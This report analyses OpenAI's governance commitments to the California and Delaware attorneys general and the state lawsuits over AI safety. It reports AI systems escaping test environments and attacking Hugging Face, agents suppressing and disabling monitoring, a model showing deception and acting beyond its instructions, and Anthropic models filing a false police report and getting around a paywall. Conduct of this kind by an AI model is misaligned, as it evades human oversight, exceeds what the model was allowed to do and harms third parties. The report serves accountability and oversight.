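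Which duty applies therefore depends on whether a matter is classed as safety, and the PBC's managers and directors usually make that decision first. Having the same people on both boards matters most at this point. Once a matter is classed as safety, a director owes the same duty to the mission on either board, but until then a PBC director has a financial reason to class it as something else. Kolter, who attends the PBC's meetings without a vote, is well placed to object if that happens.

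### One sentence on teenagers

The agreements contain surprisingly little about children, given the September letter. Paragraph 12 of the MOU is a single sentence in which OpenAI promises to "continue to undertake measures to mitigate risks to teens and others". The Statement of No Objection has a matching paragraph, though Jennings's office left it out of the commitments listed in its press release.

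The governance terms specify which committee has which power, who may chair it and what its chair may see, but paragraph 12 sets no measurable standard. It does not mention age verification, which Bonta had called for a month earlier, or even the parental controls that OpenAI had already launched. OpenAI could probably withdraw those controls without breaking its promise, as long as it kept some other measure in place. The word "continue" also suggests that OpenAI's existing measures were enough.

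On 12 September, a week after the letter, Bonta endorsed a more exact rule, Bauer-Kahan's Assembly Bill 1064. It would have barred companies from offering children a "companion chatbot", one that simulates a lasting human relationship, if the chatbot could foreseeably encourage self-harm, offer therapy, engage in sexually explicit exchanges or do certain other things. From 2027, companies would have had to reasonably determine that a user was not a child. The attorney general could have sought up to $25,000 per violation, and parents could have sued. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in mid-October, and the MOU that Bonta's office signed two weeks later included none of those standards.

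Neither office has explained why the promise contained so little. Possibly this was because they were reviewing a corporate transaction, which suited terms about boards and shares better than rules for how a chatbot should talk to a 15-year-old. OpenAI may also have resisted anything more exact. The general safety terms could protect teenagers better than the paragraph written for them. If the SSC decided that ChatGPT's behaviour toward a distressed child was a safety issue, it could require changes, and the PBC's directors could not put revenue first. The agreements leave the committee to decide whether to take up the matter.

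## Can the promises be enforced, and were they kept in the first year?

If OpenAI breaks one of these promises, the attorneys general would have to take the company to court. The MOU identifies a court where Bonta's office can bring a case and gives the office some ways to find out beforehand what OpenAI is doing, but it lists no fines or other penalties.

### What California could enforce

Bonta's office learns about OpenAI mainly through meetings. Under paragraph 18 of the published text (California Attorney General, 2025), senior people from the PBC must be available to meet every quarter, and more often if needed. Members of the nonprofit board's Mission & Strategy Committee must be available twice a year. OpenAI must also supply "timely information about its operations and progress towards its mission". The paragraph does not require anyone from the SSC to attend, and neither side has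 to publish what they discuss.

The nonprofit must give the office at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control of the PBC, a change to the PBC's mission, a material cut in the rights of the Class N stock, or a move of either headquarters out of California. The 21 days start only when the office has all the material facts. The notice requirement doesn't give the office a veto, so if it disliked a proposal it would have about three weeks to negotiate or ask a judge to intervene. The office can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense, but only to review these transactions, so it would have to use its own money to hire a specialist to judge whether a model was safe to release.

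Disputes under the MOU go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, whose jurisdiction both sides accepted. That avoids a fight over whether OpenAI must answer to a California court for these promises. However, the MOU defines the directors' duties by Delaware law, which a California judge might have to apply. The agreement has no end date, and neither side can terminate it without the other's written consent.

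The most likely remedy is a court order requiring OpenAI to do what it promised, such as publish a report. If OpenAI disobeyed, it would be in contempt of court, which carries penalties. Damages would be a poor remedy because the state loses no money when OpenAI breaks a promise. A judge could easily tell whether a report had been published, but would find it much harder to decide whether directors had really ignored profit when they approved a model.

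A court would probably treat the MOU's terms as binding, though the drafting gives OpenAI some room to argue against enforcement. The terms appear under the heading "Representations", a word that lawyers use more for statements of fact than for promises, but the next line reads "It is therefore agreed" and most of the terms describe what OpenAI "will" do. The only parties are the attorney general and the nonprofit, so a court would probably have to order the nonprofit to use its control over the PBC, which builds and sells the models.

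The office's promise not to object depends on OpenAI having supplied accurate information and left out no material facts. If OpenAI misled the office, Bonta could argue that he is free to challenge the recapitalization. But a judge would be reluctant to unwind it now, since OpenAI raised another $122 billion in March 2026. A more practical threat is an ordinary charity-law suit against the nonprofit's directors for neglecting the mission. The office reserved its right to bring one, and courts can remove a charity's directors in serious cases.

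Less is public about how Delaware can enforce OpenAI's commitments. The Delaware Department of Justice described them as a condition of Jennings's decision, but its announcement does not mention a court or penalty. Her Statement of No Objection has its own clauses on meetings, 21-day notice and paid experts, according to Not For Private Gain. Her strongest legal basis for enforcement is probably her role as representative of the nonprofit's beneficiaries, which she would have even without the Statement.

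### The critics' objections

Many critics doubted that anyone inside OpenAI would use the powers the agreements preserved. In CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California*, Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation said of the people who sit on both boards, "There's a bazillion conflicts of interest here." The MOU limits the overlap slightly and requires training for directors who serve on both. Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor, was more hopeful. He thought the SSC was meant to have a "pretty active role" under the deal, though much would depend on who its members were and how close they were to OpenAI.

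Some directors also have business ties to the company. The MOU requires a majority of the PBC's directors to be independent, but the PBC's own board decides whether a relationship compromises a director's judgment. By Not For Private Gain's count in September 2026, six of the nonprofit's ten directors had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. The six included David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, who joined both boards in July and whose companies are OpenAI customers.

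Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. The failure within days of the nonprofit's best-known attempt to do so, the dismissal of Altman in 2023, supports his argument. In the same article, Bonta promised to keep "a close eye on OpenAI".

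Better evidence against him came in May 2026, when Kolter testified in Musk's trial. He said that the SSC had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models", had caused other delays by asking for more data, and had met no pushback. So the nonprofit has slowed the company down, but OpenAI has not disclosed which models were delayed, why, or for how long. The delays may predate the MOU, because the committee already had this power in 2024. They also don't show what would happen if management refused a request.

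In November 2025, Not For Private Gain raised a more practical objection, that it was unrealistic to expect part-time directors alone to oversee a company with thousands of employees. The SSC had four members at the time, and Kolter told the Associated Press that its work covered "the entire swath of safety and security issues", as Fortune (2025) reported. The MOU addresses this concern by requiring the PBC to lend the nonprofit the staff it reasonably needs.

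The nonprofit has shown little sign of using this right to strengthen its oversight. It made its first full-time hires in March 2026, and by September it had no chief executive and no publicly known staff for supervising the PBC. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the PBC is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". His description is hard to reconcile with an agreement that gives a committee of the nonprofit the power to halt a release.

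The *OpenAI Report Card*, an advocacy website from October 2026, treats proper staffing of the SSC as a requirement of the MOU. But the MOU contains only a general duty for the PBC to lend staff, so if the nonprofit never asked for help with the SSC, the PBC probably broke no promise. The nonprofit's directors might still be neglecting their duties, which would be a separate claim under charity law.

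The report card appears to come from EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 California civic groups. It describes a May 2026 letter to Bonta as its writers' own, and the Economic Security Project announced a letter to him from that coalition. Its members include the San Francisco Foundation and LatinoProsperity, which led the 2025 petition against the restructuring. Russell reports in *OpenAI skeptics ask Calif. AG Bonta to investigate execs' ties* that the coalition has also asked Bonta to investigate a contract with the chipmaker Cerebras. The report card values the contract at $20 billion and says that Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo, a member of the SSC, personally hold equity in Cerebras.

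### The record after one year

The table draws mainly on Not For Private Gain's September 2026 review and adds later events. The reviewers opposed the original restructuring but marked most terms as met or presumably met. They often had to presume because OpenAI has published so little.

| Commitment | Public record by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Nonprofit control through Class N stock | In place |
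| Second nonprofit-only director within a year | Christiano, appointed in September 2026 |
| Public report at least once a year | Apparently none yet |
| Regular meetings with the attorneys general | Nothing public about their timing or content |
| 21 days' notice of major changes | No known event that required it |
| SSC power to delay or halt releases | Two formal requests for delay, dates unknown |
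| Contract giving the SSC an approval right | Text not public |
| Staff and resources for the nonprofit | Contract not public, no known oversight staff |
| Independent committees of the PBC's board | No public confirmation of their members |
| Measures to reduce risks to teenagers | New protections, which some experts consider inadequate |

On 9 September 2026, seven weeks before the deadline, OpenAI named Paul Christiano as the second director to serve only on the nonprofit's board. Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend, from 2017 to 2021, and later worked on testing frontier models for the US government. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he also joined the SSC and may attend the PBC's board meetings but not vote. He remains a government adviser but will recuse himself in that role from OpenAI matters and all model evaluations.

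The report card calls this the "bare minimum", and on one reading it falls short of that. Paragraph 14 of the MOU promises that "at least one current NFP director" besides Kolter will serve only on the nonprofit's board. OpenAI also said a second director would "transition" to that role, which suggests that someone would give up a seat on the PBC's board. Nobody is known to have done so. OpenAI added a newcomer instead. Because Vélez and Vince had joined both boards, nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors now sit on both.

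Jennings's version asks only for two nonprofit directors who are not on the PBC's board, and OpenAI now has two. There is no public sign that Bonta's office objected to the difference. An objection would be odd, because Not For Private Gain had itself asked for a new director with relevant expertise, and Christiano has more of it than most existing directors. If the SSC's other members have not changed, two of its five members are now not on the PBC's board, compared with one of four before.

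The PBC does not seem to have published its first annual report by early December 2026, more than a year after the recapitalization closed on 28 October 2025. The MOU sets no exact date, so OpenAI could say the report is still coming, but the delay is the clearest apparent lapse in the record and one of the easiest for a court to correct. The report matters because so much else is hidden. Not For Private Gain called for it to explain how OpenAI defines "safety and security" and when the SSC has used its powers.

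OpenAI's finance chief told employees in August 2026 that it would be a public company in 2027 or sooner. There is no known notice to either attorney general about a share offering, though OpenAI would not have to publish one. A share sale alone does not require 21 days' notice, but OpenAI would have to give it if the sale changed who controls the PBC or materially reduced the rights of the Class N stock.

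Even without such a change, issuing new shares can slightly weaken the nonprofit's position. Not For Private Gain estimated that the nonprofit's ordinary stake fell from 26% to about 22.3% in the March 2026 funding round, if all the shares sold were new. With one vote per share, the other shareholders would need about 86% of their votes to remove a PBC director against the nonprofit's wishes, down from 90%. A large public offering would lower that figure further.

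### Did OpenAI drop safety from its mission?

The report card also accuses OpenAI of removing safety from the nonprofit's mission during the restructuring. The accusation is based on OpenAI's tax return for 2024, released in November 2025, which Fortune reported had left out the word "safely" that appeared in earlier returns. The change has some legal weight because, as *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) pointed out, the tax authorities can use the mission statement in a return to judge whether a charity is keeping to its mission.

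The MOU, however, protects the mission as stated in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, regardless of how a tax form summarises it. The certificate's 2020 wording includes supporting efforts to distribute AGI and its benefits safely. It does not mention safe development, which the Delaware Department of Justice included when it described the mission in October 2025. Not For Private Gain found no public change to the mission in the following months. The charge is therefore accurate about the tax return but, on the public evidence, wrong about the legal mission. A director who ignored safety could not use the tax return's shorter wording as a defence.

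Under this heading, the report card also says that OpenAI has dissolved four safety teams since the restructuring. This conflicts with the report card's more detailed account, which spreads the closures over roughly two years.

### Who stopped GPT-6.1 Astra?

In September 2026 OpenAI held back a valuable model, a decision the safety terms were meant to make possible. It cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond its instructions without checking back.

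There is no public evidence that the SSC asked for or approved the decision to scrap Astra 6.1. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) describes it as a "seemingly unilateral" decision by OpenAI. The company had also delayed the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, while it strengthened protections against cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) attributes that delay to the Preparedness Framework and does not mention the SSC. Kolter's testimony does not cover either decision because he gave it in May, months before both.

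The committee may well have been involved in private. OpenAI had said the SSC would supervise the inquiry into a July incident in which the company's agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. But if managers shelved GPT-6.1 Astra on their own, the decision is evidence of their caution but did not test the nonprofit's control. Jackson credited OpenAI for the decision but thought a government should have the power to make it, since rival developers might release a similar model anyway.

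## Can existing law reach AI developers that were never charities?

In July 2026, nearly nine months after the October 2025 agreements, OpenAI lost control of models it was testing. Hundreds of its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little human direction, got out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. They reached five customer datasets, according to a Hugging Face statement quoted in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

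Both attorneys general who had reviewed the restructuring opened investigations, and Bonta sued in November. He relied on laws that apply to businesses in general, so he could bring the same kind of case against a developer that was never a charity.

### From subpoenas to a lawsuit

Alabama's attorney general announced an inquiry on 24 August into what the state called a "massive" data breach (Priest, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). California Attorney General Bonta's office announced a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena on OpenAI on the 30th. The office said it was also monitoring the wider AI industry's compliance with state law (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

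Baker (2026) reported on 2 November, in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*, that Delaware had followed with its own investigative subpoena. Jennings could justify such a subpoena in two ways. As the representative of the nonprofit's beneficiaries, she could ask whether its directors had overseen safety as the mission requires. Under Delaware's consumer-protection law, she could ask whether OpenAI had misled the public. Only the consumer-protection power would also reach Anthropic or Google.

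California sued on 16 November, less than seven weeks after its subpoena. The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law (UCL), the state's general statute against dishonest and unfair business practices, and a Civil Code section on public nuisance. The caption cites no charity law, and the complaint's opening paragraphs do not mention the MOU.

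Bonta named both the nonprofit and the PBC as defendants, which lets him seek an order that binds the company that runs the tests as well as the board whose safety committee can restrict them. Suing the nonprofit also puts his office in an awkward position, because any penalty against it would come from charitable assets that the office has a duty to protect.

### Did OpenAI mislead the public?

The UCL prohibits business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent, and the state needs to prove only one of the three. "Fraudulent" is broader here than in an ordinary fraud case. Bonta must show that OpenAI's statements were likely to deceive members of the public, but not that OpenAI meant to lie or that anybody relied on the statements and lost money.

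He alleges that OpenAI assured the public it ran experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight, but left out or removed safeguards from the models it was testing. In the weeks before the attack, he says, the company ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. He also alleges that OpenAI failed to set up the continuous monitoring its own Preparedness Framework called for, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026).

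OpenAI has supplied some of the most damaging evidence. It says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face contacted it days later, which is hard to reconcile with constant oversight. OpenAI could argue that its assurances were too general to mislead anyone, or that they described other tests, so much will depend on their exact wording.

Bonta also accuses OpenAI of hiding how often this happens. Xinhua reported that he alleges OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 losses of control to investigators but had disclosed only 27 publicly. The gap looks bad, though some of the undisclosed incidents may have been minor, and OpenAI did give the state the higher number.

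The other two parts of the UCL are harder to predict. To prove that a practice was "unlawful", the state must show that OpenAI broke another law. Hacking statutes are an obvious candidate, but they usually punish people who knowingly break into a computer, and courts have not settled whether a company does so when its software breaks in without its knowledge. California's courts disagree about how to decide whether a practice is "unfair" to consumers. Under one test, a judge would weigh the practice's harm against its usefulness, and OpenAI could argue that dangerous models have to be tested somewhere.

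Bonta wants court orders to end the practices, restitution of money OpenAI obtained improperly, the surrender of profits, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. The total penalty depends on how the judge counts violations. If each of 80 incidents were one violation, each of the two defendants would owe $200,000. If the judge counted every person who received a misleading assurance, and there were one million of them, each defendant could owe $2.5 billion. Profits would be hard to calculate because tests on unreleased models earn nothing directly. The most important remedy for safety is probably an order that changes how OpenAI runs its tests.

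### Is OpenAI's testing a public nuisance?

A public nuisance is conduct that harms or endangers the community. California must prove that OpenAI created or helped create a harmful or dangerous condition, that the condition affects a considerable number of people, and that it substantially and unreasonably interferes with their rights. If the state succeeds, the judge can order OpenAI to remove the danger, a remedy called abatement.

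Bonta alleges that the danger extends to any computer or network connected to the internet. He cites the attack on Hugging Face, as well as unauthorized access to and attacks on code databases, public information websites and foreign government databases containing health information.

Courts disagree about how broadly this old doctrine applies. In *People v. ConAgra Grocery Products* (2017), a California appeal court upheld the liability of companies that had promoted lead paint for homes, knowing it was dangerous. In 2021, Oklahoma's supreme court threw out an opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson, partly because the company did not control its drugs after selling them.

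OpenAI has a weaker argument about control than a drug company, because it was running the agents itself and had not sold them. Its argument about harm is stronger than a drug company's, because an attack on a company's servers mainly injures that company and its customers, and the known victims are a limited number of organizations. Bonta therefore has to persuade the judge that the continuing risk of further attacks already interferes with the public's rights.

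Whether the risk continues is disputed. OpenAI reported in August that it was isolating its test environments more strictly, tightening internet access and adding monitoring. It paused training of its most capable models on 25 September and resumed on 1 October, according to Headwaters Wire. But in early October it disclosed that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Bonta used that disclosure in the complaint, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026).

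OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. He has some support from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. It has told Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models under test, or on written instructions to restrain them, according to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026). A shared problem would not excuse a false statement by OpenAI about its own tests, but it is a better objection to the remedy, because an order against one company would leave its competitors free to continue the same practices.

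The suit was less than three weeks old in early December, so OpenAI's formal answer was probably not yet due.

### Why Bonta looked beyond the MOU

Paragraph 23 of the MOU left Bonta's office free to bring other claims, including claims under the UCL. Unlike the MOU, the UCL carries penalties. Bonta can also use it directly against the PBC, whereas only the nonprofit signed the MOU.

The suit nevertheless bears on how well the MOU has worked. In the MOU, OpenAI promised the office "timely information about its operations". Bonta now alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", some blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. Pusateri says OpenAI has engaged constructively with the office and published detailed technical and independent reports.

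If Bonta is right, OpenAI may have broken its promise as well as resisted the subpoenas. But the MOU does not specify which information OpenAI must supply, so the company could argue that the promise covers general briefings but not the details of every failed test. A subpoena lists the information the state wants, and a judge can order the company to comply.

If OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening, Bonta could not have learned of it then from the MOU's quarterly meetings. But his staff could have used those meetings to ask how closely OpenAI monitored its tests.

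### What each kind of law can do

| | Whom it can reach | What the state needs | What the state can obtain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charity law | OpenAI | A threat to the charity's purpose or assets | Terms on who controls the company and who can halt a release |
| UCL | Any business with a sufficient connection to California | An unlawful, unfair or deceptive practice | Court orders, penalties and repayment |
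| Public nuisance | Anyone who helps to create the danger | A substantial and unreasonable danger to many people | An order to remove the danger |

Charity law let the attorneys general influence OpenAI's governance before anyone had proved that a model caused harm. But they obtained their terms while OpenAI urgently needed a transaction to go through. Without that transaction, they would have had to persuade a judge that the nonprofit's directors were neglecting its mission.

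The UCL and nuisance law apply even without a transaction, and in principle a judge can use them to stop a misleading practice or a threatened nuisance before anybody is hurt. But outsiders will find it hard to prove that a company's private tests are dangerous, and this suit came only after hundreds of agents had attacked another company. General law may therefore reach more developers than charity law does but take effect later.

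Charity law would give attorneys general almost no power over OpenAI's main American competitors. Google and xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot and now belongs to SpaceX, are ordinary businesses. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation (PBC), like OpenAI's business arm, but no charity controls it. Delaware law lets shareholders with a large enough stake sue a PBC's directors for failing to balance its public benefit against profit, but it gives the attorney general no comparable role. Jennings therefore could not have asked Anthropic for a safety committee in return for her consent to a restructuring.

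The UCL can reach all three. In November 2026, Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and The Alliance for Secure AI tried to use it that way by suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX together. In their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), the four advocacy groups argue that none of the companies has a realistic plan to prevent harm from its AI systems. Their examples include two involving Anthropic's models, which submitted a false report to the Philadelphia police and got around a paywall to reach vote-count data in the state of Georgia.

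This suit could fail if the groups cannot show that they lost money or property because of the practice they are challenging. The UCL has required this of private plaintiffs since 2004, but Bonta would not have to show it if he sued as attorney general. The groups also seem to have less to use against Google and xAI. In the opening of the complaint, they rely largely on warnings from the companies' own people, such as a Google DeepMind paper that described harms that could "permanently destroy humanity". Such a warning may help prove that a company knew of a danger, but it does not show what the company did wrong.

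Both suits could therefore encourage developers to say less about safety. Bonta accuses OpenAI of breaking its published safety policies and notes that the company has warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. He would have a weaker deception claim against a developer that had made fewer promises and warnings, even if its tests were just as dangerous.

### Other states

States with no special connection to OpenAI's charity have also sued the company. Florida sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June 2026 for deceptive practices, negligence and public nuisance, among other claims, and asked for up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026). In the complaint, the Florida Attorney General called ChatGPT's effects a "dangerous public nuisance" and sought to hold Altman personally liable.

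Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found that the states mainly accused OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety, especially to parents. The states shared lawyers, and their complaints shared long passages of text. Most of the harms they describe involve conversations with ChatGPT, such as encouragement of suicide or dangerous medical advice. Iowa added a separate count about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents, a month before California sued over the same subject.

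The eight states also treat OpenAI's nonprofit status as part of a façade of safety. The charitable purpose that gave the California and Delaware attorneys general their authority is therefore being used as evidence in consumer cases elsewhere. The argument is weakened by the nonprofit's continuing control of the PBC, which OpenAI can prove by citing its commitments to California and Delaware.

Nine state courts may now consider similar claims in parallel and could reach different answers about what OpenAI must do. Coordinated cases can also end in one settlement. In August 2026, Meta agreed to a $12.1 billion settlement with a group of states that includes child-safety reforms, according to *AG Jennings announces largest Big Tech settlement in history* (State of Delaware News, 2026). Consumer-protection law can therefore force changes on a large company that was never a charity. But the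 settlement came almost three years after many of those states sued Meta in October 2023, and frontier AI changes a great deal in that time.

A company may also run out of money before states finish enforcing the law against it. In October 2026, Delaware and other states were asking for protections for children in the bankruptcy of the chatbot company Character.AI, according to State of Delaware News' *AG Jennings seeks consumer protections in Character.AI bankruptcy* (2026).

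### What SB 53 adds, and what federal law could take away

California also has a statute written for frontier AI, SB 53, in force since January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, and report certain serious incidents to the state within 15 days. It also bars them from making materially false statements about their compliance. Only the attorney general can enforce the penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation.

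SB 53 partly removes the advantage of keeping quiet, because it requires large developers to publish a framework. The framework must also cover catastrophic risks from the company's internal use of its models, and the state can enforce the law before an accident happens. But the developer chooses most of what the framework contains. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group Midas Project, described the law's demands as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it, Fortune (2026) reported. Johnston's group had accused OpenAI of failing to do even that when it released a coding model in February. Bonta's office said only that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws.

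The statute's duty to report incidents is narrow. Loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring counts only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An attack like the one on Hugging Face might fall outside both definitions. The UCL has no such threshold, which may help explain why Bonta used it. He could still rely on a breach of SB 53 to show that a practice was "unlawful" under the UCL.

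New AI statutes also attract constitutional challenges. In December 2025 xAI sued Bonta over a different California law, which requires developers to disclose information about their training data, calling it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). A developer would find it harder to challenge the UCL as a whole, which has applied to ordinary businesses for decades, but could still object to a particular court order.

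Congress could override state law, which is called pre-emption. In 2025 a budget bill included a provision that would have discouraged or blocked state regulation of AI for years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a state's statute. No federal law appears to have displaced SB 53 since then. The UCL is probably even safer from pre-emption than SB 53, because most proposals target rules written for AI. One 2025 draft expressly exempted general laws on unfair or deceptive practices, as long as they did not burden AI disproportionately.

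OpenAI has argued for national rules. In a letter about California's safety legislation, OpenAI (2025) wrote that national bodies can run safety tests "that a state simply cannot do", because some tests need access to sensitive information and national security expertise. It added that Chinese companies were unlikely to obey American state laws and would benefit from them. The point about expertise applies even more to a lawsuit, because a judge in San Francisco may have to decide how securely a company should contain an experimental model. But OpenAI was recommending voluntary testing arrangements, which give the public no remedy when a company refuses to cooperate.
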